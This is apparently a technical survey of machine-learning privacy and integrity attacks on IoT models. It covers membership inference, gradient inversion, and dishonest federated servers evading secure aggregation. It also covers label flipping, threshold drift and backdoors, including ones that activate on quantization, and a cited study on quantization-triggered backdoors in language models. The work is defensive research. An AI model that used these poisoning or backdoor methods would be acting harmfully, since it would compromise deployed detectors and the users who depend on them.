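If a model is trained with differential privacy at an ε of 1 and a negligible δ, no attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify more than 0.27% of the training set's members. At an ε of 5, the limit is 14.8%, which is high enough to allow a serious attack. Jebreel and Sánchez treat an ε of at most 1 as meaningful protection.

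The usual way to train such a model is DP-SGD, which changes each training step in two ways. It first clips the gradient g of every record to a maximum length C:

g ← g · min(1, C / ‖g‖).

It then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation σC to each entry of the sum. In the example detector, the malicious flow's gradient for the three weights and the bias is (−0.087, −0.044, −0.033, −0.109), with a length of 0.15. If C is 0.1, clipping shortens the gradient to (−0.058, −0.029, −0.022, −0.073). With σ = 1, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 0.1, enough to hide this one flow. But if 1,000 flows each contribute about −0.05 to the same entry, the noise hardly changes their total of −50. The model can therefore still learn common patterns, though the noise tends to hide rare ones.

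Johansson and colleagues applied DP-SGD to the N-HiTS electricity forecaster. The table shows how many training windows DTS then found at a 0.1% false positive rate, and how much the forecaster's mean absolute error rose.

| Training | Windows found | Increase in forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | – |
| Clipping only | 5.7% | 4% |
| Clipping and noise, σ = 0.8 | 4.9% | 11% |
| Clipping and noise, σ = 1.0 | 3.3% | 19% |

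The strongest setting more than halved the attack's success but made forecasts about a fifth worse. The study gives no ε, so these results can't be matched to a particular privacy guarantee. A supplier would have to decide whether the added privacy is worth the loss of accuracy, and it may not be for a model trained on data from all its customers.

DP-SGD usually protects a single record, which here is one window of sensor data, but each customer supplied 14,881 windows. If all of a customer's windows change together, the ε in the guarantee can grow up to 14,881-fold, which leaves the customer practically no protection. To protect all of a customer's data, the developer must clip that customer's total contribution to each training step, which usually requires more noise, or more customers to keep the same accuracy. The study did not measure user-level attacks on the protected models, so it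 doesn't show how much DP-SGD would help a customer in practice.

Less demanding measures are worth taking first. In tests by Jebreel and Sánchez, methods that reduced overfitting weakened the LiRA attack without making the model less useful. Starting from a model already trained on other data weakened the attack further and improved accuracy. A classifier can also return only its label, but a forecasting model can't do this because the attacker uses the forecast itself.

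### Quantization

Quantization rounds a model's parameters, which might also obscure the traces that individual training records leave in them. Fu, Li and Wang (2026) tested this in *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, using eight attacks and six quantization methods. At 8 bits, the most common choice on microcontrollers, quantization made almost no difference to the attacks' success. At 2 bits, most attacks did no better than guessing, but the models were often useless. With one method, a network's accuracy fell to about 1% even on its own training data.

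Results at 4 bits depended on the model. For the image network ResNet-18, one attack was right 87% of the time before quantization and 82% to 86% of the time after quantization with five of the six methods. For MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, the accuracy of most attacks fell to between 50% and 62%. According to Fu and colleagues, the results differed because quantization made MobileNetV2's outputs similarly uncertain for members and non-members, while ResNet-18's outputs stayed more certain for members.

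Zhang (2025), in *Bits for Privacy*, is more optimistic and reports that using 4 bits or fewer can reduce leakage up to tenfold, with some loss of accuracy. The disagreement probably comes partly from different measures of leakage. An attack's accuracy can't fall much below 50%, so the tenfold reduction must be in another measure.

Fu and colleagues also conclude that existing defences add little protection to quantized models and make them less useful. Their figures only partly support this. Differential privacy, dropout (switching off random units during training) and a third method cut one attack's accuracy on full-precision ResNet-18 from 85% to between 50% and 56%, and they worked about as well at 8 bits. Quantization added little to the protection these defences gave. They also measure usefulness by accuracy on the training data, which a defence against memorisation is supposed to lower.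 Accuracy on new data would be a fairer test of the recommendation to use light dropout.

### Pruning and multiple versions

The effect of pruning on leakage seems to depend on what the developer does after removing the parameters. *GECKO* (2020) found that aggressive pruning alone reduced both leakage and accuracy, but retraining the pruned model to recover accuracy raised leakage above that of the original model. *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks* likewise found that pruning in repeated rounds increased memorisation. This is probably because each round fits the model to the same records again.

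Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Against Membership Inference Attack*, found the opposite with their own pruning algorithm, which lowered attack accuracy by up to 13.6% while keeping the model's accuracy competitive. Pruning can therefore help, but developers can't assume that a standard pruning tool will do the same.

A smaller version of a model can help an attacker who also has access to the original, even if it leaks less. In *CompLeak*, Li, Gao and colleagues attacked VGG16, an image network, and a version with 90% of its parameters removed. Their attack was right 56.7% of the time on the original alone and 52.9% on the pruned version alone. Combining the two models' outputs raised accuracy to 79.9%, because pruning had changed the outputs for members and non-members in different ways.

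This matters for IoT because a manufacturer might offer a full model in the cloud and a compressed copy on its devices. The attacker in *CompLeak* needed similar training data and knowledge of how the manufacturer had compressed the model. Still, a manufacturer that tests each version separately could miss most of the leakage, so it should also test them together.

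## Reconstruction of data and inference of group properties

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover a record from the model's outputs, the gradients a device sends during federated learning, or the intermediate values it sends during split inference. In membership inference, by contrast, the attacker already has the record. Property inference reveals only a fact about the training data as a whole, such as whether the household that supplied it has children.

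### Model inversion from outputs

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart demonstrated model inversion, the best-known attack on outputs, in 2015. Given a face-recognition model and a person's name, the attacker starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it to maximize the model's confidence that the image shows that person.

On the example detector, where z = 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃ − 1, the same search ends at (1, 1, 0), the flow with the highest attack probability (z = 5, p = 0.993). No real flow has the maximum number of packets and no duration. The attacker has learned which feature values raise the detector's attack probability, but nothing about any flow in its training data.

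Model inversion attacks on complete models typically recover what a class looks like, not individual records, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*. This limitation is the usual objection to model inversion, but how much it matters depends on the class. In a face recogniser, each class is one person, so a typical member of the class still shows that person's face. In a fault predictor, the class "worn bearing" might cover thousands of pumps, and a typical vibration pattern would not identify any customer.

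### Reading an input from a gradient

An attacker can recover the actual record from its gradient. As shown earlier, the example detector's gradient is (p − y)x for the weights and p − y for the bias. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient cancels p − y and leaves the input x.

For the malicious flow used throughout, a gateway would send gradients of −0.0873, −0.0436 and −0.0327 for the weights and −0.1091 for the bias. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the flow's features, (0.8, 0.4, 0.3), up to rounding. The negative bias gradient also reveals the label, because p − y is negative only for an attack. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) showed in *iDLG* that gradients reveal the correct label in deep classifiers too.

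A device usually averages the gradients of several records, called a batch, before sending the result. If the gateway adds the benign flow (0.2, 0.5, 0.6) to the batch, division gives (−0.21, 0.57, 0.80). This matches neither flow, and the negative packet count reveals the error to the server. Two malicious flows would give a point between them, which could be mistaken for a real flow.

The same division works on a fully connected first layer of a neural network. For each unit, it gives a mixture of the records that activated the unit, and if only one record did, it recovers that record exactly. It doesn't work on the convolutional layers of most camera models, which apply the same few weights across the image.

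### Gradient matching

For such networks, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, replaced division with a search. The attacker starts with a random input x′ and label y′, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts both to bring it closer to the gradient the device sent:

minimise over x′ and y′ the value of ‖∇L(θ, x′, y′) − ∇L(θ, x, y)‖².

The attacker knows the parameters θ because the server distributes them. Zhu and colleagues recovered small photographs almost perfectly this way, but they used untrained networks and replaced ReLU units with smoother ones to help the search.

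*TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient matching to electricity forecasting models that train on smart meters. Each record contained one day of readings and the next day's readings, which the model had to predict. The table shows the reconstruction error, on a scale from 0 to 2, when the server attacked a convolutional model trained on half-hourly readings from London. An error of 0.2 means readings are typically off by about a fifth, and 0.78 means they are off by more than a factor of two.

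| Records per update | Error for the first day | Error for the following day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.208 | 0.000002 |
| 2 | 0.278 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.539 |

When each update is based on one record, an attacker can recover the following day's data almost exactly, using a formula similar to the division above. With two simpler networks, the first day's data could also be recovered almost perfectly. Sending an update after every record therefore gives a meter's data very little protection.

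Batches of four make reconstruction harder, but an attacker can regain some accuracy by assuming that consecutive days are similar. On a second electricity dataset, this assumption cut the first-day error for batches of four from 0.515 to 0.163. Forecasters built entirely from GRUs, units that keep a running memory of a sequence, revealed only the general trend.

Images are harder to recover. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that gradient matching works less well with larger batches, higher-resolution images and better-trained models, and that doubling the resolution weakens the attack more than doubling the batch size does.

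Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested gradient inversion by an honest server under favourable conditions, with one image per update and a known label. The server still recovered nothing useful from three object detectors in their normal training mode. One of them, YOLOv8-nano, leaked faint shapes, but only in a mode that developers don't use for training. Of five modern image classifiers with 224 by 224 pixel inputs, only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable image.

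Valadi and colleagues excluded attackers who already have a model of what the device's images look like. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) uses such a model, an image generator trained on similar pictures, to reconstruct 128 × 128-pixel images of faces from updates to a vision transformer. The generator can add plausible detail that was not in the gradient, so a sharp reconstruction may show the wrong face.

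Regulators have already acted on this risk. Valadi and colleagues describe a pilot in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmissions after heart failure. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the model's weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. The model used tabular data, as many sensor models do, so the reassuring results on photographs don't show whether the authority was right.

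### When the server is dishonest

The server sets each device's starting parameters, so a dishonest server can choose ones that leak more. Suppose it makes two first-layer units respond only to packet count, one switching on above 0.5 and the other above 0.1. The malicious flow, at 0.8, switches on both, while the benign flow, at 0.2, switches on only the second. If the later layers treat both units alike, subtracting the first unit's gradient from the second's leaves only the benign flow's contribution, and division recovers that flow exactly.

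Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, did this with 1,000 units and narrowed the intervals between thresholds over several rounds. They also found an algebraic test for whether an interval contains a single record. Without it, an attacker can't easily distinguish a real record from a mixture of several. The attack recovered all 2,048 of a client's census records in 11 rounds, with no false ones.

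Rounding errors kept the attack from recovering every record in motion data from phones. Diana and colleagues had used 64-bit arithmetic to limit such errors, and the lower precision common on small devices would probably cause more.

Local training also weakens the attack, because the thresholds shift with every step a device takes before sending an update. The table shows how many of 1,024 census records the attack recovered after 30 rounds.

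| Passes over the data per round | Batches of 128 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 correct, 18 false | 804 correct, 182 false |
| 2 | 419 correct, 20 false | 863 correct, 116 false |
| 5 | 259 correct, 27 false | 547 correct, 138 false |

Smaller batches mean more steps per pass, so the attack does worst in the bottom left of the table, though it still recovered a quarter of the records there.

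The search works only if a device trains on the same records round after round. A meter that used each day's readings once and deleted them would give the server only one attempt.

A device can also inspect the parameters before it trains on them. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a lightweight statistical check and argues that, with such checks in place, dishonest servers are not a serious threat. That may be too optimistic for IoT, where the company that runs the server often also writes the device's software and could leave the check out. The check is more useful against an intruder who has taken over the server but can't change the devices.

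### Reconstruction in split inference

In split inference, a device sends intermediate values for every input it processes, so the server can try to reconstruct live camera images as well as training data. Liu, Zhu and colleagues point out that encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, since the server receives the values in usable form.

In 2019, He et al. demonstrated attacks that reconstruct an input image from the intermediate values computed by the model layers on a device. An attacker who knows those layers can search for an image that produces the same values. An attacker who can only query them can feed in other images, record the outputs, and train a second network to turn the values back into images. FIA-Flow, an attack described in *What Your Features Reveal* (2025), needs this training only once and then reconstructs each new image in a single step.

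One defence is to run more layers on the device. Suppose a sensor splits the example detector's work with a server. If the sensor sends the three products 4x₁, 2x₂ and −3x₃, the server can recover the input by dividing each product by its weight. If the sensor sends only their sum minus 1, which is 2.1 for the malicious flow, the server can't determine the input, because (0.8, 0.4, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.45, 0.2) both give that score.

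Depth protects the input only if the layers discard information in this way, which many do not. Liu, Zhu and colleagues reconstructed images accurately even from the sixth and final layer of a vision transformer, which still carried 256 sets of values for different patches of the image. In residual networks, whose shortcuts carry earlier values forward, cutting the network somewhat deeper sometimes made reconstructions slightly better.

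They found that protection improves abruptly where the values stop describing the particular image and start to describe its class. To find this point, a developer can compute, for each layer and class,

R² = average of ‖h − μ‖²,

where h is the intermediate values for one image and μ is their average over the class. When R² is small, all images in the class produce nearly the same values, and little remains to distinguish one from another.

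Cutting the network at this point raised the mean squared error of reconstructions more than fourfold compared with an early cut, but a fourfold increase in squared error only doubles the typical error per pixel. The point also depends on the type of data, so a developer can't copy a setting from another product. If it lies near the end of the network, the device has to do most of the computation that split inference was meant to spare it.

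### Property inference

A property-inference attacker usually trains many shadow models, some on data with the property and some on data without it. The attacker then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their parameters or outputs, and applies it to the target model.

Aly, Al-Ali and colleagues (2023), in *A Blackbox Model Is All You Need to Breach Privacy*, tested whether an attacker could infer facts about a household from a model that forecasts its electricity use. They gave the attacker half-hourly readings from 80% of a set of 4,233 Irish homes, and the attacker trained a separate forecaster for each home. The attacker then fed every forecaster random numbers, repeatedly fed its forecasts back in as input, and used the final forecast as the model's signature. A classifier was trained to link these signatures to eight facts, including whether the home had children, whether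 someone lived there alone, and whether the main earner had retired.

For the remaining homes, the attacker needed only to query the forecaster. In the best case, the attack scored 1% below a classifier that had the household's actual readings. This comparison shows how much of the readings' information the forecaster reveals, but not how often the attacker is right. About 71% of the homes had no children, so an attacker who always guessed "no children" would be right that often.

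*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses little privacy risk, because it reveals a general fact about a dataset and not about a particular person, but makes an exception for devices whose training data concern one or a few people. The argument therefore applies to a forecaster trained on data from a whole city, but not to one trained on a single household's data.

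Inference attacks can threaten a company's trade secrets even when no individual's privacy is at stake. *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue* (Brunner and Montuoro, 2024) describes competing manufacturers that jointly train a model to predict defective components. When one manufacturer starts making a new component, its defect rate changes, and so do the updates it sends to the shared model. A participating rival can look for this change by comparing the model's weights and internal values from round to round, perhaps to time its own product launch. In tests on standard benchmark data, not factory data, such an attacker detected subtle shifts, sometimes long before they became obvious in the model's accuracy.

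The attack can also target individual updates. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) describes how Melis and colleagues inferred whether a property was present in a participant's data and when it first appeared.

Large batches don't prevent this, because the average gradient still reflects the group's makeup, even though it obscures single records. In the example detector, if every flow in a gateway's batch resembles the benign flow, the average bias gradient is 0.27. If three in ten resemble the malicious flow, it falls to 0.16. With these typical values, a server can use a batch of ten flows or ten thousand to estimate how much of the gateway's traffic is malicious.

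### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of many devices' updates without seeing any individual update. In the version Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts.

The two gateways in the earlier federated-learning example trained on 300 and 100 flows and got weights of 4.2 and 3.8. Each gateway multiplies its weight by its number of flows, which gives 1,260 and 380. If the secret number is 500, the first gateway adds it and sends 1,760, while the second subtracts it and sends −120. The server adds the two values to get 1,640, then divides by 400 flows to get the correct average of 4.1. Real protocols draw the secret numbers from a range so large that a masked value reveals nothing, and they can recover when a device drops out.

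Against an honest server, secure aggregation has much the same effect as a larger batch. If 100 meters each train on four records, the server receives a combined update from 400 records, and gradient matching already worked poorly with four. However, the server can no longer check individual updates for poisoning.

Secure aggregation doesn't hide facts about the group, and it protects small groups poorly. With only two gateways, either can subtract its own contribution from the total to obtain the other's.

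A dishonest server can get around secure aggregation without breaking the cryptography. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021), the server sends a working model to its target and sends the other devices parameters that keep the model's units inactive. Those devices then return gradients of zero, so the sum is the target's own update, however many devices take part. In *LOKI* (2023), the server gives each device different filters, so that their contributions appear in separate parts of the sum. With 100 devices, this recovered 76% to 86% of the training images, compared with less than 1% for the best earlier attack.

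Devices could detect both tricks by comparing checksums of the models they received, but this wouldn't expose a server that sends every device the same manipulated model. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025), an earlier version of the threshold attack, could use such a model to recover records from the sum given enough rounds, though not necessarily to identify whose they were.

*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes another defence, designed for attacks that isolate one device's data in a few entries of the summed model update. The server sees an entry of the sum only if enough honest devices contributed to it. The drawback is that the server also learns which entries each device changed.

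### Added noise

A device can add random noise to its update before sending it, which helps protect its data even if the server is dishonest. Zhu and colleagues measured how much this noise reduces model accuracy on the CIFAR-100 images.

| Variance of the noise | Gradient matching | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | 76.3% |
| 0.0001 | Succeeds | 75.6% |
| 0.001 | Succeeds, with visible flaws | 73.3% |
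| 0.01 | Fails | 45.3% |

Noise strong enough to stop the attack made the model nearly useless. Zhu and colleagues instead recommended pruning, which sets the smallest gradient entries to zero, and found that it stopped their attack once it removed more than 20% of the entries. Pruning did not prevent reconstruction of electricity data, where Meijer and colleagues still recovered readings with an error of about 0.01.

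They also showed why a defence needs testing against an attacker who expects it. Noise raised the error of their own attack from almost zero to 0.593. But an attack trained on gradients with the same kind of noise had an error of 0.222, so its readings were typically off by only about a quarter.

Noise reduces accuracy less when many devices take part, because it partly cancels in the average. If each device adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.003 with 1,000 devices and 0.058 with three. A maker of thermostats can therefore add much more noise per device than three factories that share a defect predictor.

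To preserve accuracy, each device can add only a little noise to its update and rely on secure aggregation to hide the update until it is combined with others and the noise adds up. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) defeated this combination with fake devices. If the server groups one real device with 99 fake ones that add no noise, it can subtract their known contributions, leaving the real update with very little noise. The paper advises people to take part only if they trust the server or their own device adds enough noise to protect them.

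Even then, noise that hides each record may not hide a property of the whole dataset, because a change in a factory's defect rate affects thousands of records at once. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found statistically significant property leakage on two datasets after applying differential privacy. To conceal a change in production, the factory would need enough noise to mask its entire contribution, and with only two partners, little of that noise would cancel out.

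## Poisoning of training data and hidden triggers

Poisoning attacks insert false information into training, unlike reconstruction attacks, which extract information from it. The attacker may want the trained model to make errors in general, to make a specific error that benefits the attacker, or to contain a backdoor that stays hidden until its trigger appears.

### How false data gets in

An attacker can poison a model without access to the developer's computers. The simplest way is to manipulate what a real sensor measures, for example by putting a heater next to a thermostat. Liu and colleagues warn that attackers can tamper with IoT sensors to manipulate training data.

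A detector that learns normal behaviour from live traffic can be poisoned while it learns. Suppose it monitors a camera for ten days and sets its alarm threshold 20% above the camera's average packet rate. The camera normally sends 100 packets a minute, so the threshold would be 120. If malware makes the camera send 500 a minute on one of those days, the average rises to 140 and the threshold to 168.

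Attackers can also poison training data with false labels. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (Singha, Bi and colleagues, 2024) examines this attack on a radar system that recognises hand gestures. The false labels could come from the people who record the gestures, users or websites that supply ready-made data, or an outside company that trains the model. People checking the data would struggle to spot them because a push and a pull are hard to tell apart in a radar image.

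A manufacturer that uses a public dataset, a pretrained model or a supplier's update also trusts everyone who could have changed it. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this risk to the tools that compress models for small devices. The attacker may also be an employee. The paper mentions a ByteDance intern who allegedly planted malicious code in the company's AI training system in 2024.

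### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker chooses data knowing that the victim will then train on it:

maximise over P the value of A(θ*), where θ* = argmin L(θ, D ∪ P) over θ.

Here D is the clean data, P is the poison, L is the training loss, and A measures how well the trained model serves the attacker. The victim solves the inner problem by training. To solve the outer problem exactly, the attacker would have to train a model for every possible P, so attackers approximate the solution.

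A detector that uses only packet rate might be trained on eight labelled flows. The benign flows have rates of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the attacks have rates of 6, 7, 8 and 9. Training picks the threshold with the fewest errors, which is 5, midway between the two groups. An attacker wants a flow with a rate of 7 to pass and can change two labels. Changing the labels of 1 and 9 doesn't help, because 5 still gives the fewest errors. Changing 6 and 7 to "benign" moves the threshold to 7.5, so the flow passes. The detector then makes no errors on its training data, so the developer has no reason to be suspicious.

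This attack is called label flipping. In clean-label poisoning, every label stays correct. The attacker could instead make a compromised camera upload three large but harmless files, each creating a flow with a rate of 7. These flows are benign, but a threshold of 5 now misclassifies three flows and a threshold of 7.5 misclassifies only two, so training chooses 7.5.

### Label flipping in experiments

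*Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* (Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues, 2026) compared label flipping with three other kinds of poisoning on three IoT traffic datasets. The other three were inserting extreme values, inserting artificial outliers, and making malicious flows resemble benign ones. Label flipping did the most damage, reducing accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and a neural network were the most affected, while a random forest and gradient boosting were more robust.

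In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested label-flipping attacks on IoT detectors that update with every new flow. Their defence, a form of adversarial training, added an example made with the same attack to each training batch. The table shows the accuracy of four detectors when the attacker flipped none, 40% or all of the labels.

| Detector | No defence: 0 / 40% / 100% flipped | With defence: 0 / 40% / 100% flipped |
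|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8% / 19.1% / 5.8% | 42.9% / 29.6% / 54.3% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6% / 28.6% / 5.5% | 11.2% / 15.3% / 90.6% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2% / 83.9% / 5.8% | 12.3% / 7.6% / 5.8% |
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2% / 94.2% / 5.8% | 5.8% / 5.8% / 5.8% |

The Hoeffding Tree's 94.2% accuracy with 40% of labels flipped is weak evidence that it withstands the attack, because a model that gave every flow the more common label would score the same. That label still covers about 59% of the data after flipping, so such a model's predictions would not change.

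With the defence in place, Streaming Random Patches did best when every label was wrong and very badly when none was. This is probably because there are only two labels, so flipping a flipped label restores the correct one. The defence would then supply correct labels under a total attack and wrong ones when there is no attack, which makes it useless in practice.

For the gesture radar, Singha and colleagues used 10,650 recordings from 25 volunteers. Accuracy was 96% to 98% with correct labels and about 70% when 20% of the labels were randomly wrong. The more accurate of their two training methods also lost accuracy faster, because it learns by comparing pairs of recordings and one wrong label spoils many pairs.

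### Slow drift in a detector that retrains itself

A detector that keeps updating gives the attacker more time. Suppose the camera's detector starts with an average of m = 100 packets a minute and raises an alert above 1.2m. Each day it updates the average with the rate x that it has just accepted:

new m = 0.9m + 0.1x.

An attacker who controls the camera sends exactly 1.2 times the current average, m, each day without raising an alert. The new average is 0.9m + 0.12m = 1.02m, so the threshold rises by 2% a day.

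| Day | Average | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 |
| 1 | 102 | 122.4 |
| 10 | 121.9 | 146.3 |
| 26 | 167.3 | 200.8 |

A jump to 200 packets a minute on day 0 would trigger an alert, but on day 26 it passes.

The operator could require approval whenever the average grows more than 5% in 30 days. An attacker who stayed just under that limit could still reach the same threshold in a little over ten months, a short time for a device that may stay in place for years. A limit relative to the original average works better. If the average can't exceed 120 without approval, the threshold can't exceed 144, however long the attacker waits. The drawback is that someone also has to review legitimate changes, such as new firmware that sends more video.

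Software that detects changes in a data stream may not help much against poisoning. In tests by Nwokoye and colleagues, one such method raised no alarms for the Leveraging Bagging algorithm on clean data and 15 when 40% of the labels were flipped. For the Hoeffding Tree algorithm, it raised 13 alarms in both cases.

Some detectors store old examples and retrain on them at each update so that they can still detect earlier attacks. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) flipped every label in such a store, which held 1% of the earlier data, and accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%. An attacker would need write access to the store, which is much more than the ability to send traffic.

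### How a backdoor works

To plant a backdoor, the attacker chooses a trigger and a target label, adds the trigger to some training examples, and gives them the target label. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the loss that the victim then minimises as

Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ ℓ(θ, x′ⱼ, yₜ).

The first sum is over the clean examples, and the second is over the examples x′ that contain the trigger and have the target label yₜ. Training lowers both sums, so the model learns its normal task and the backdoor together.

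Suppose the small intrusion detector has a fourth feature, x₄, which is 1 if the gaps between packets follow an unusual rhythm and 0 otherwise. The attacker adds malicious flows with this rhythm, labelled "benign". Training on them lowers all the weights of the features they contain. Correctly labelled flows pull the first three weights back up, but none of them has the rhythm, so nothing pulls back the fourth. If its weight ends at −5, the score becomes

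z = 4x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃ − 5x₄ − 1.

A malicious flow with its usual timing still scores 2.1 and triggers an alert. If the attacker sends the packets in the trigger rhythm, which is all it takes to activate the backdoor, the same flow scores −2.9 and the detector gives it an attack probability of 5%.

Researchers evaluate a backdoor with two metrics. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns the target label. An effective backdoor scores high on both, so a developer who measures only clean accuracy will miss it.

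Ariffin and colleagues planted a timing backdoor of this kind by changing the timing features of stored benign flows. Overall accuracy stayed between 97.8% and 99.9%, while in six of nine tests, 95% to 100% of attack flows with the trigger went undetected. The other three tests gave impossible success rates of 150% to 220%. The team had counted how many more attacks the poisoned model missed than an unpoisoned one, then divided by the number of flows with the trigger, so ordinary differences between the two models could inflate the result. Average performance over the attack types fell more than overall accuracy, so an operator who tracks each type separately has a better chance of noticing the poisoning.

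Wearables are vulnerable too. Developers who lack motion recordings sometimes train on synthetic ones. In *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih (2026) used a generator of synthetic recordings to plant a backdoor in an activity recogniser. They call their 10% injection rate very small, but an attacker would have to supply one recording in ten.

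*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) uses the word "backdoor" in a different sense, for an attack that alters wearable data on its way to an already trained model. This is an evasion attack because the attacker never interferes with training.

### Triggers in front of a camera

Triggers made by editing pixels are of little use to someone standing at a door, so Wenger and colleagues tested objects that people can wear. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven objects, and trained face-recognition models on them. Six of the objects, including sunglasses and a bandana, worked well as triggers once 15% to 25% of the training photographs were poisoned. With 25% poisoned, sunglasses worked every time on one network, and its accuracy on photographs without a trigger stayed at 100%. Earrings worked only 69% of the time and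 cut that accuracy to 92%, because the models relied less on the edge of the face.

Few attackers could supply a quarter of a company's training photographs, but attacks on object detectors may require much less poisoned data. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, and the attack's success rate levelled off once more than 0.9% of the training data was poisoned. However, people unconnected to the attack also hold umbrellas, so they would activate this backdoor by accident, which might expose it.

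Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, criticise earlier backdoors for object detectors for their unrealistic assumptions and lack of physical testing. They report that their method transfers better from synthetic to physical triggers. *DETOUR* (2026) uses an ordinary mug as its trigger and trains the backdoor on views of it from several angles, in many positions and sizes. Attackers prepare printed patterns for evasion in a similar way, but in *DETOUR* the model learns to recognise the object.

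### Backdoors that appear after compression

Manufacturers usually quantize a model before putting it on a small device, and an attacker who trains the original model can plant a backdoor that quantization activates. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes this as a supply-chain threat, since the released model appears harmless until a customer quantizes it.

Suppose a trigger switches on ten extra features in the small detector, four with a weight of −0.6 and six with a weight of 0.4. These weights sum to zero, so the trigger has no effect. If compression rounds each weight to the nearest whole number, the four become −1 and the six become 0. The trigger now adds −4, which lowers the malicious flow's score from 2.1 to −1.9. Rounding to the finer 8-bit scale used earlier would change the total by only about 0.06, so an attack on an 8-bit model has to combine small errors in many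 more weights.

In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), an early demonstration on small photographs, the backdoor succeeded 9% to 29% of the time at full precision and 96% to 100% after 4-bit compression. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) achieved a similar effect with the standard 8-bit conversion in TFLite, a tool developers use to put models on IoT devices.

Chen and colleagues attacked the compression tool instead of the training. Their altered tool rounds each weight up or down to favour the backdoor where this does little harm to normal accuracy. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 photographs and compares accuracy with that of a model compressed to the same number of bits by an unaltered tool.

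| Network | Attack success, 4 bits | Accuracy change, 4 bits | Attack success, 8 bits | Accuracy change, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.8% | −0.2 points | 35.1% | −3.2 points |
| VGG-16 | 99.9% | −0.6 points | 61.3% | −0.6 points |
| Vision transformer | 99.99% | +0.9 points | 99.2% | −0.3 points |

This attack is weaker against 8-bit convolutional networks, which most microcontrollers run. Chen and colleagues point out that the most limited devices may need networks that use 4 bits or fewer.

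Switching to another compression method is an unreliable defence. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) reports that using a different method from the one the attacker expected can suppress the attack, but can also restore it. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) proposes running a supplied adapter (a small add-on for a language model) with both the original and the compressed model and looking for new errors. If a backdoor needs a trigger, this test can reveal it only if the test inputs contain that trigger.

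A manufacturer that still has the original model can also compare the weights before and after compression, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Ordinary rounding never moves a weight by more than half a step, so larger moves are suspicious, though some legitimate tools also make them to preserve accuracy. Repeating the compression with a trusted copy of the same tool would be a clearer check.

### Filtering the data

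Singha and colleagues filter training data by comparing each recording with the 250 most similar ones and finding the most common label among them. They then train mainly on recordings whose label matches it. This kept accuracy above 90% when 40% of the labels were wrong, or 80% if the errors were random.

The second result makes sense because, with six gestures, random errors are split among five wrong labels. When 80% of labels are wrong, about 20% of the recordings of a push still have the right label, while each wrong label has only 16%, so the right label wins the vote. An attacker who expects the filter would relabel pushes only as pulls. Relabelling just over half of the pushes, less than 9% of the whole dataset, could make "pull" win the vote. In the tests, such fixed swaps caused larger errors than random ones, although accuracy stayed above 90% with up to 40% of labels wrong.

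Clean-label poisoning can cause a filter to keep the poisoned samples and remove real attacks from the training data. In the one-feature example, the attacker added three harmless flows with a rate of 7. A filter that compares each flow with its three nearest neighbours would keep these flows and discard the real attack at 7, because all three of the attack's neighbours are benign.

### Records of where data came from

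A provenance record lists who or what supplied each example, and when. With a digital signature, it can also show that nobody has altered the example since. If an operator finds that one gateway was compromised, they can use the record to delete that gateway's data and then retrain the model. Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting and auditing stored examples, which would make their attacks much harder.

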